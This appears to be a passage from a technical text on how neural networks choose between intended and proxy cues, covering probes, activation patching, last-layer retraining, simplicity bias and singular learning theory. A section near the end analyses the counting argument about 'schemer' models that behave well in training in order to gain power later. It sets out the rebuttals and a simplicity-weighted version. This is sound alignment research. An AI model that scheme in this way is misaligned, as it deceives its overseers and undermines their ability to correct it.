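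In a larger network, a cue usually corresponds to a direction in representation space rather than to a single number. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the "superposition" hypothesis, which holds that networks store more cues than they have numbers by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. For example, two numbers can hold five cues if their directions are spaced 72° apart in a plane. If two neighbouring cues are both active at strength 1, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. Errors of this size are tolerable as long as few cues are active at once.

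### Present, readable and used

A cue is *present* in a representation if its numbers vary at all with the cue. It is *readable* if a probe, a small classifier trained on the representations of a frozen network, can predict it. It is *used* if changing the cue inside the network would change the output.

A representation can contain a cue that a given probe cannot read. For example, the cue might be whether two numbers in the representation have the same sign. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers, cannot classify all four combinations of signs correctly, but a probe with an extra layer can.

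A cue can also be readable without being used. In the two-number classifier, a probe recovers the background perfectly even when the weights are (1, 0) and the output ignores it. A better probe could not show whether the classifier uses the background, because all three settings of the weights share one representation and any probe gives the same result for all three. The settings differ in the computation that comes after the representation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, make the same point about software that screens job applicants, where an outside observer can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the applicant's score depends on it.

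To find out whether a network uses a cue, someone has to change the cue and watch the output. A conflict test does this from the outside, by changing the picture. *Activation patching* does it from the inside. The researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites part of the representation with the value it takes on another input, and lets the remaining layers finish. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the background, and z and z′ are the representations of two pictures, the patched representation is

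z − (z·v)v + (z′·v)v.

This replaces the first picture's background value with the second's and leaves every component orthogonal to v unchanged. If we patch a land background into the representation of a duck on water (b = g = 1), the score changes by 0 with weights (1, 0), by −2 with (0, 1) and by −1 with (½, ½). The patch therefore distinguishes three classifiers that no probe could tell apart.

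If the patch's direction v includes information about the bird as well as the background, the patch changes both. The direction that best detects a cue may also differ from the direction in which the representation moves when the cue changes. On Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues got better results using the average difference between pictures with water and with land behind the bird than using the direction a probe had learned.

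They also showed that a real network can largely stop using a cue that is still readable from its representation. They built a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training pictures, and trained DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on it. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. They then estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and added a penalty for any effect of that direction on the output. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With some forms, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly. With the most accurate forms, even a newly trained nonlinear probe could no longer detect it.

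### Which of two redundant cues survives

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used probes to study how training affects the representation of two equally predictive cues. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They then trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on data in which two of these properties always went together, so either one predicted the label perfectly.

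One property was always much easier to decode than the other. In both architectures, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Untrained networks with random weights already showed the same order, so probing an untrained network takes little compute and gives a hint about which cue training will favour. In AlexNet, the less decodable cue sometimes became harder to decode than it was before training, even though it predicted every label.

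Networks can even prefer a less predictive cue if it is easier to extract. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half the digits carried an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, which depends on a combination of digits. The networks preferred the easy cue even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue agreed 90% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the hard cue only in networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. If this pattern were general, a network that relied on a proxy would contain little recoverable information about the intended cue.

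Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test was only 38.4%, but it scored 94% on test pictures with a plain grey background, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. It had therefore learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as a network trained without scenery. Its earlier training on ImageNet must have helped, but the team obtained similar results without pretraining.

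In those tests, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. When the halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and got 0% on the worst mismatched group. A linear probe could still distinguish coats from dresses in its representation with high accuracy. The probe failed with cars and trucks, which are harder still, but succeeded once the halves were mismatched in 1% of the training pictures. So the two papers differ less than they seem to. Suppression is worst when the proxy cue has no exceptions and the intended cue is much harder, and many practical datasets are less extreme.

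### Retraining only the last layer

If the intended cue can be read from the existing representation, changing the weights on that representation may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained network and kept the earlier layers frozen. They fitted the new layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives accuracy before and after.

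| Dataset and proxy cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour (gender) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs (negation words) | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxicity (groups mentioned) | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, this slightly beat the group-based training of Sagawa and colleagues, and it needs group labels only for the held-out examples. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the fault lies in the weights on the features, not in the features.

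An ImageNet experiment in the same paper suggests a limit to retraining only the last layer. Image networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the natural texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

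Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for the reason in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Maps of what activated individual neurons showed that some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when there was one. The retrained last layer still used some of these mixed neurons. The maps shown are selected examples, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate, but they fit the fact that changing the last layer's weight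 on a mixed neuron turns both cues up or down together.

The mixing may also increase in later layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that representations from earlier layers are often far more useful on new distributions. Classifiers trained on them without any data from the new distribution were often competitive with a last layer retrained on such data.

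Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to its reliance on misleading cues. They trained pairs of networks side by side, with some layers shared, and gave one network clean data. For the other, they replaced an average of 127 of every 128 examples with versions in which a misleading cue matched the label. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of clean test images after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Giving clean data to the last layer alone removed 67% of that difference. Across three datasets and four architectures, the reduction ranged from 67% to 88%, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues.

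The opposite swap, however, with only the last layer trained on skewed data and all the layers below trained on clean data, produced almost none of the extra errors on Waterbirds (at most 0.6% of the difference). A last layer trained on skewed data relied on the background only if the representation from the layers below favoured it. The errors therefore require both a representation that favours the proxy cue and a last layer that relies on it, and correcting either one removes most of them.

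Retraining the last layer also needs held-out data with better group balance than the training set. Earlier experiments had suggested that retraining helps even when the held-out examples are equally unbalanced, a puzzling result if they contain no new information about the cues. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested several explanations and found that the benefit came mainly from better balance between the groups. When the balance matched that of the original training, retraining brought no improvement. The frozen representation supports more than one rule, and the balance of the retraining data determines which one the last layer learns.

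Whether a network learns the intended cue as well as an easier proxy may depend on how rare exceptions to the proxy are. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained on data with an easy proxy cue and a harder intended one. They proved that if exceptions are rare enough, the intended cue stays suppressed even when there is enough data to learn it in isolation. With a constant share of exceptions, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both cues, in separate groups of neurons. A new last layer should work best in this second case.

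### Do the data fix the internal code?

Mixed neurons would matter less if more data reliably separated them. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possibility for it. Reizinger and colleagues distinguish the identifiability of a model's behaviour from that of its parameters, and note that one can also ask whether observations determine how hidden variables produce those observations.

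They do not, in general, and a rotation shows why. Suppose two independent hidden quantities determine every picture in a collection, z₁ for the size of the bird and z₂ for the brightness of the background. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45° and flips one of them. The new quantities are also independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, because a round cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Each of them, however, mixes size with brightness. A model that starts from u₁ and u₂, converts them back to z₁ and z₂, and then draws the picture produces the same pictures with the same probabilities as the original model, so no collection of unlabelled pictures, however large, can be used to tell the two models apart.

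In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that this does not depend on bell curves. For any two or more independent hidden factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor with every other without changing the distribution of the data. One can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and undo the stretching. Learning separate factors from unlabelled data is therefore impossible without inductive bias in the model and matching structure in the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

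The theorem still allows a cue to be read from a mixed code. In the example, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals z₁ exactly, so a linear probe works as well as before. But it is hard to know which direction to read or patch, and overwriting u₁ alone would change both the bird's size and the background's brightness. Labels can provide the information needed to find the right direction, which unlabelled data lack. The 64 birds that Fel and colleagues showed on both backgrounds provided it because only the background differed within each pair.

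Researchers also want to find such directions without naming the cues in advance. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which describes each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. According to Levine, mathematicians have proved that such a list is unique, apart from order and scale, if each input activates only a few directions and the combinations vary enough. Cues in real networks tend to occur together, which breaks the second condition. This is a problem for studying ambiguity, where the cues of interest nearly always occur together.

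### Different circuits for the same arithmetic

Small networks that learn arithmetic allow researchers to work out the whole computation. A popular task is addition modulo a prime p, the same wrap-around arithmetic as in the example with nineteen numbers. One algorithm that networks learn is called the "clock". It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

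cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that do something else. The "pizza" algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

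The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network computes which line the midpoint is on. In an idealised version, the score for c is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor is close to zero when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. With p = 59 and k = 1, the factor is 1 for 5 + 5 but 0.03 for 0 + 29. With k = 2, the factor for 0 + 29 is 0.999, so a network can compensate for near-zero factors by combining several values of k. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can decide which algorithm it learns, and that some networks run both.

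Groups are a wider class of systems with a multiplication table, such as the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. Levine describes work by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda on networks that learn such tables. The networks represent the elements as matrices and multiply those. Every finite group has a fixed set of basic matrix forms, and each network uses only some of them. The selection varies with the random seed, and nobody can yet predict it.

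How different these solutions are depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and related circuits are all versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which combines several approximate answers in the manner of the Chinese remainder theorem. Levine also cites a proof by Marchetti and colleagues that, for certain networks whose output is unchanged when a group acts on the input, the weights must take the group's basic matrix forms.

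A network that gets the whole table right has learned the intended rule, whichever circuit it uses. These examples therefore show ambiguity about the mechanism, not the answers. This ambiguity becomes a safety problem when inputs go beyond anything in training, because the output then depends on which mechanism the network learned.

### Do larger models converge?

Some of this variety might disappear as models grow. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that large networks are approaching a shared representation of the world. They compared models by checking whether items that are close together in one model's representation are also close together in another's. More capable vision models had representations more similar to each other, and the representations of more capable language models were closer to those of vision models. One of their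 explanations is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. Agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Later results are mixed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between the representations of different text models without matched examples, which would be impossible if the representations had little geometry in common. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with network size for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the overlap in which items are neighbours remained.

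Theory does not guarantee convergence either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that two models can make almost identical predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have dissimilar representations, although wider networks in its experiments learned more similar ones. Levine points to work by Wentworth and Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models with equal predictions must translate into each other, but whether large language models meet those conditions is a separate question.

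Similarity scores can also miss the cue that matters. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard cue in their strings of digits. The network encoded both cues, but its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy cue alone. Easy cues produced more consistent representations from run to run. Two large models may therefore score as highly similar mainly because they share the easy cues.

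Models with identical representations could still use different cues, as with the three settings of the two-number classifier. The hundred copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights but differed widely in how much they relied on the proxy rule. Still, convergence between representations could make it easier to control which cue a model uses. Fel and colleagues argue that larger models encode abstract concepts in forms that are easier to read and that carry over between contexts. If so, designers might need only a few examples, like the 64 birds, to specify which cue a model should ignore.

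## The preference for simple rules and where it comes from

In most of the experiments so far, the networks' inductive bias favoured the easier cue. Researchers usually attribute this to *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

Another explanation does not rely on any special property of the training method. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If simple functions take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, almost any search for weights that fit the data will tend to find a simple function. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. What counts as simple depends on the language used to describe functions, and here the network's architecture determines that language.

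### Why simple functions take up more space

Suppose a network has 10 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden neurons and one output. If we leave out some technical details, the hidden neurons have 1,000 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones. Each weight can take one of 256 values, including zero. Suppose also that a smaller network, with only two hidden neurons, gives the right answers. The large network reproduces it if two of its neurons copy the small network's weights and the other 98 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 20 incoming weights and all 100 outgoing ones. The remaining 980 incoming weights can take any value, because the network multiplies their effect by zero.

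A random setting of the weights therefore computes this function with probability at least 256⁻¹²⁰. For a function that needs 50 hidden neurons, the same construction fixes 600 weights and gives a lower bound of 256⁻⁶⁰⁰. These are only lower bounds, but the first is 256⁴⁸⁰ times the second.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, used this redundancy to prove a theorem about *guess and check*. This method draws random weights until a setting classifies every training example correctly, and then stops. Let p be the probability that a random setting agrees with the small network on the whole data distribution. Guess and check then needs about 1/p draws at most. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Among 1/p draws, the expected number of bad functions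 that pass is therefore below e^(−εn)/p, which becomes tiny once n is well above log(1/p)/ε. The full theorem guarantees an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε.

In the example, log(1/p) is at most 120 × log 256, or about 665, so about 13,500 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. A standard bound that counts all 1,100 weights would require about 122,000 examples.

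For networks with many layers, this proof needs weights with a limited number of possible values. With continuous weights, the exact copies of a small network generally have zero volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by counting slightly perturbed copies, which works if small changes to the weights barely affect the output. If a network of width w and depth d closely matches the truth, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. If an adversary corrupts m of the n training labels, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. Even with unlimited data, this bound is informative only if the share of corrupted labels is well below 1/W, so it gives little assurance for wide networks with noisy labels.

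Both theorems concern error on the training distribution. Buzaglo and colleagues treat any function that agrees with the small network on that distribution as equivalent to it, so a proxy rule counts as equivalent to the intended rule if the two agree there. Suppose the proxy needs two hidden neurons and the intended rule needs 50. Weights chosen at random from those that fit the training data would then probably follow the proxy, and the guarantee of low test error would still hold.

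### Measuring the preference

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how often random weights produce each function. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

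They drew up to 10 billion random settings. If all functions were equally likely, even one repeat would be extremely unlikely, but some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable parameters, in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function would therefore turn up about once in 89 draws. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

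The frequent functions were all simple, as measured by how well the list of 128 outputs compresses. Information theory gives a reason for this. A function with probability P can have a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. If the network itself is easy to describe, anyone with that description can decode it, so the function's shortest description K cannot be much longer than the code. Rearranging gives

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

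where the constants a and b depend on the network and on how one approximates K. This is only an upper bound. A frequent function must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relationship when a larger image network with random weights labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. To apply their results to trained networks, though, they had to assume that gradient descent samples roughly uniformly from the weights that fit the data.

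They also could not vary the strength of the bias much, so some other property of the network might have explained its good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, solved this problem with a ten-layer network on the same 128 inputs. With their choice of activation function, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

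Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The more strongly biased networks came close to this. If the probability falls only by a factor of √2 per bit, functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as likely as those of complexity 20, although each one is much less likely.

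Mingard and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to predict the complexity of the functions that gradient descent would find. They multiplied the total probability of each level of complexity by the chance that its best functions would fit the training data. The predictions matched trained networks well across several targets and training-set sizes. Their 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, also reports that networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 generalised worse when the bias was weaker, but these networks were too large for the same calculation. The preprint does not settle whether gradient descent adds useful biases of its own.

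### Guessing the weights of an image network

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the volume hypothesis by training image networks through guess and check. In slides on the work, titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang describes a network with more than 10,000 weights, trained on 2 to 32 examples to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 pictures. The same network could classify every training picture correctly and get all 10,000 test pictures wrong, so bad solutions existed. Guess and check still found networks about as accurate as those from gradient descent.

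This result depended on comparing networks with similar losses, after rescaling their weights. Chiang notes that gradient descent would otherwise do much better, because it finds solutions with lower losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, who had drawn the starting weights for gradient descent uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already very low once the network classifies the training pictures correctly, and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess and check hardly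 changed.

Guessing would score about 50% on this task. Random weights that fit 16 pictures therefore do much better than chance, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent does better still, so the best solutions must take up only a small part of the space of weights that fit the pictures.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved the results of gradient descent but barely affected guess and check, so they attribute the benefit to gradient descent. Making it deeper worsened the results of both methods, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simpler model, guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth. The two papers' results on depth conflict, so its effect probably depends on the kind of network and task.

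These experiments are hard to extend because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples. They are good evidence that architecture alone creates a strong bias, but they cannot show how much of a large language model's behaviour comes from that bias.

### Volume in singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes volume more precisely. It applies to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution over all settings of the weights and assigns more probability to those that predict the data well, rather than choosing a single setting.

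Let K(w) be the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictions of the model with weights w, so that K(w) = 0 for a perfect model. Let v(ε) be the share of the prior on weights with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε approaches zero, this near-optimal volume shrinks as

v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ [log(1/ε)]^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, m is its *multiplicity*, and c is a constant. When λ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly, so good settings are more common.

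Levine illustrates this by comparing the losses w² and a²b². The table adds a²+b², an ordinary bowl-shaped loss with two weights. The prior is uniform over weights between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Share with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.8% | 1/2 |

The loss w² is below ε on an interval of length 2√ε, which gives λ = 1/2. For a² + b², the corresponding region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. A bowl with d weights has λ = d/2. But a²b² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form a cross instead of a single point. The area close to the cross is

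4√ε [1 + ½ log(1/ε)],

which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Although this loss has two weights, its learning coefficient is the same as for one.

A network can have this loss if it contains a neuron it does not need. Suppose the neuron has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and adds abx to the output when it should add nothing. The average squared error is then proportional to a²b². Setting either weight to zero removes the error and leaves the other free to take any value. The silent neurons in the network with 100 hidden neurons had the same kind of freedom.

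Watanabe's main formula concerns the *free energy* F_n. To calculate it, average over the prior the probability that each setting of the weights gives to all n observations, then take minus the logarithm. A low free energy means that the model and its prior predicted the data well. For large n,

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The first term, nS_n, is the loss that the true distribution would have on these data, and no model can achieve a lower loss on average. The second, λ log n, is the extra loss from not knowing the right weights in advance. With n examples, a learner can rule out most settings whose K(w) is much larger than 1/n. Roughly n^(−λ) of the prior remains, and the negative logarithm of that fraction is λ log n. The third term is a small reduction for the extra logarithm in the volume, and it vanishes when m = 1. The last, O_p(1), is a random remainder that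 does not grow with n. The expected error of the Bayesian prediction, measured as KL divergence, is approximately λ/n.

The formula also holds for the region around a single perfect solution. If two solutions have learning coefficients of 10 and 12 and the same multiplicity, the odds in favour of the first region grow roughly as n². This is consistent with the earlier result that more data cannot change the odds between rules that fit equally well, because each region also includes weights that implement its rule only approximately. As the data rule out the poorer approximations, a larger share of the region with the smaller coefficient remains.

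If the solution with the smaller coefficient follows a proxy rule, a Bayesian learner becomes more likely to follow that proxy as it sees more data of the same kind. Levine stresses that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one.

Watanabe proved the formula for Bayesian learning, but its relationship to gradient descent is an open problem. One reason to expect a link is that Khan and Rue, whom Levine cites, derived gradient descent and other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. Another is that researchers have estimated the learning coefficient around a network's weights and seen it jump during training as new internal structure forms, though most of this work uses fairly small networks. However, gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so it might never reach the region with the largest volume.

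### Simple rules that nobody intended

A preference for simple rules helps when the intended rule is simple, but it favours a proxy when the proxy is simpler. Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) tested an extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data with 250 cues that each predicted the label perfectly. For one cue, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the other 249, the classes alternated in bands, so a network had to learn several thresholds to separate them.

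A network with 2,000 hidden neurons could have combined all the cues and become much more robust, but it used only the simple one. The team showed this by shuffling the values of some cues between examples, which breaks their connection to the label. They then measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Shuffling all 249 complex cues left the AUC at a perfect 1.0. Shuffling only the simple cue reduced it to 0.5, no better than chance.

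They found the same pattern in composite pictures like those that Kirichenko and colleagues later used, where networks relied on the handwritten digit alone. All of these networks were trained by gradient descent, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the preference comes from volume. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are easier to define in that data. They define simplicity bias rigorously and show that networks with one hidden layer have it.

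On less artificial data the proxy usually has exceptions, and more data can then change which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this as a trade-off between the number of bits needed to describe a rule and the number needed to encode the data using that rule. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per picture to encode, while a bird rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total below 5,000 pictures, and the bird rule gives the shorter total above that.

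Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, networks followed the same sequence of rules as an ideal compressor. Their theory also predicts that more data sometimes does harm, by giving the network enough examples to learn a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere. The intended rule can therefore be more complex than one proxy and simpler than another.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, which reverses the usual advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits. Vision took millions of years to evolve, and engineers struggled with it for decades, so a trivial rule that appears to solve it probably depends on something superficial in the dataset. The paper uses a small network to detect such shortcuts, assuming that a small network can learn little else. This approach requires someone to know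 that the problem is hard.

### Counting dangerous goals

The volume account also bears on a dispute about whether training is likely to give an AI system dangerous goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a counting argument about "schemers", which are models that behave well in training as a means of gaining power later. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If a model scores well because it wants what training rewards, it must have a fairly specific goal.
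2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training protects its chance to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are many more schemers that score well than models with the intended goal.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The claim about schemers depends on the disputed assumption that good behaviour in training would preserve a model's goal. But most of the debate has been about whether a larger number of possible schemers means that training is more likely to produce one.

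Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argued that the same reasoning would predict that trained networks overfit. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs, so there are many more ways to overfit. Yet trained networks regularly generalise. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no known reason to favour one.

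In the experiment with 128 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training half, but only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 58 of the other 64 inputs right. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, it would practically never produce one that generalises well.

Defenders of the argument reply that the count should not give every function equal weight. Evan Hubinger, who had made a related case in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), argued that one should count algorithms, weighted by simplicity. This removes the false prediction about overfitting, because a function that gives arbitrary answers on new inputs is complex and gets little weight. Carlsmith also prefers a "hazy" version of the argument to the strict one. In his version, the many possible ways to end up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless there is some further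 reason to think training avoids them.

When goals are weighted by simplicity, the conclusion depends on quantities that the original argument leaves out. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal inside the network halves its probability, and there are a million dangerous goals, or about 2²⁰. If each takes 20 more bits than the intended goal, the dangerous goals together are about as likely as the intended one. With 10 extra bits each, they are about a thousand times as likely, and with 30, about a thousandth as likely.

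It is unclear which of these cases is closest to reality. A schemer's goal could be very simple, as Carlsmith notes, but a schemer must also work out when good behaviour serves that goal, which takes extra computation. Training on human writing may make the intended goal simple to specify, because that writing becomes part of what Ebtekar and colleagues call the model's vantage point, but it could do the same for many harmful goals.

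Belrose and Pope's objection succeeds against any argument that infers the probability of bad goals directly from their number. The experiment with 250 cues supports the objection, since the network relied on the one simple cue and ignored the 249 complex ones. But the network also performed perfectly on ordinary test data, even though the cue it used might fail elsewhere. Generalising well to ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that a model has the intended goal.

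Carlsmith's more modest claim, that many dangerous goals could be compatible with good behaviour in training, is the part of the counting argument that still holds. Good test scores alone do not rule these goals out. How likely large models are to learn them depends on the models' inductive bias, but researchers have so far measured parameter-space volume directly only in small networks on simple tasks.

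## How gradient descent favours the cue that is easiest to learn

Randomly guessed weights already favour simple rules, but gradient descent usually finds better solutions than guessing, so it must add its own bias. We can calculate this bias exactly for a linear score with two cues.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every training input be the pair (ay, by). The first number is the intended cue, with strength a, and the second is the proxy, with strength b. Both predict the label perfectly. Like the bird classifier with two numbers, the model answers +1 if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Its logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the label, so a positive m means a right answer. Here m = aw₁ + bw₂ for every example, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds

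η/(1 + e^m) × (a, b)

to the weights. The factor in front shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but the direction never changes. If the weights start at zero, they are therefore always c(a, b) for some growing number c. On the conflict input (a, −b), where the intended cue indicates +1 and the proxy −1, the score is

c(a² − b²).

With a = 1 and b = 2, this equals −3c, so the model's prediction follows the proxy, with confidence that grows during training. The strengths are squared because each cue's weight is proportional to its strength and is then multiplied by that strength.

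The two cues are equally reliable, so which one the model follows when they conflict depends only on how they are encoded. If an engineer recorded the same proxy in units four times as large, b would be 0.5 and the model would follow the intended cue. The starting weights matter much less, because training adds only multiples of (a, b) to them. The component perpendicular to (a, b) therefore stays fixed, while the component along (a, b) grows until it is larger.

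### When the proxy sometimes fails

Now flip the proxy in a fraction e of the training examples. At the first step m is zero everywhere, so all examples count equally and the average push on the proxy's weight is b(1 − 2e) instead of b. After that step the conflict score is proportional to

a² − b²(1 − 2e).

With a = 1, b = 2 and e = 0.01, this is −2.92, close to the value of −3 without exceptions. The first step would favour the intended cue only if more than 37.5% of the examples were exceptions.

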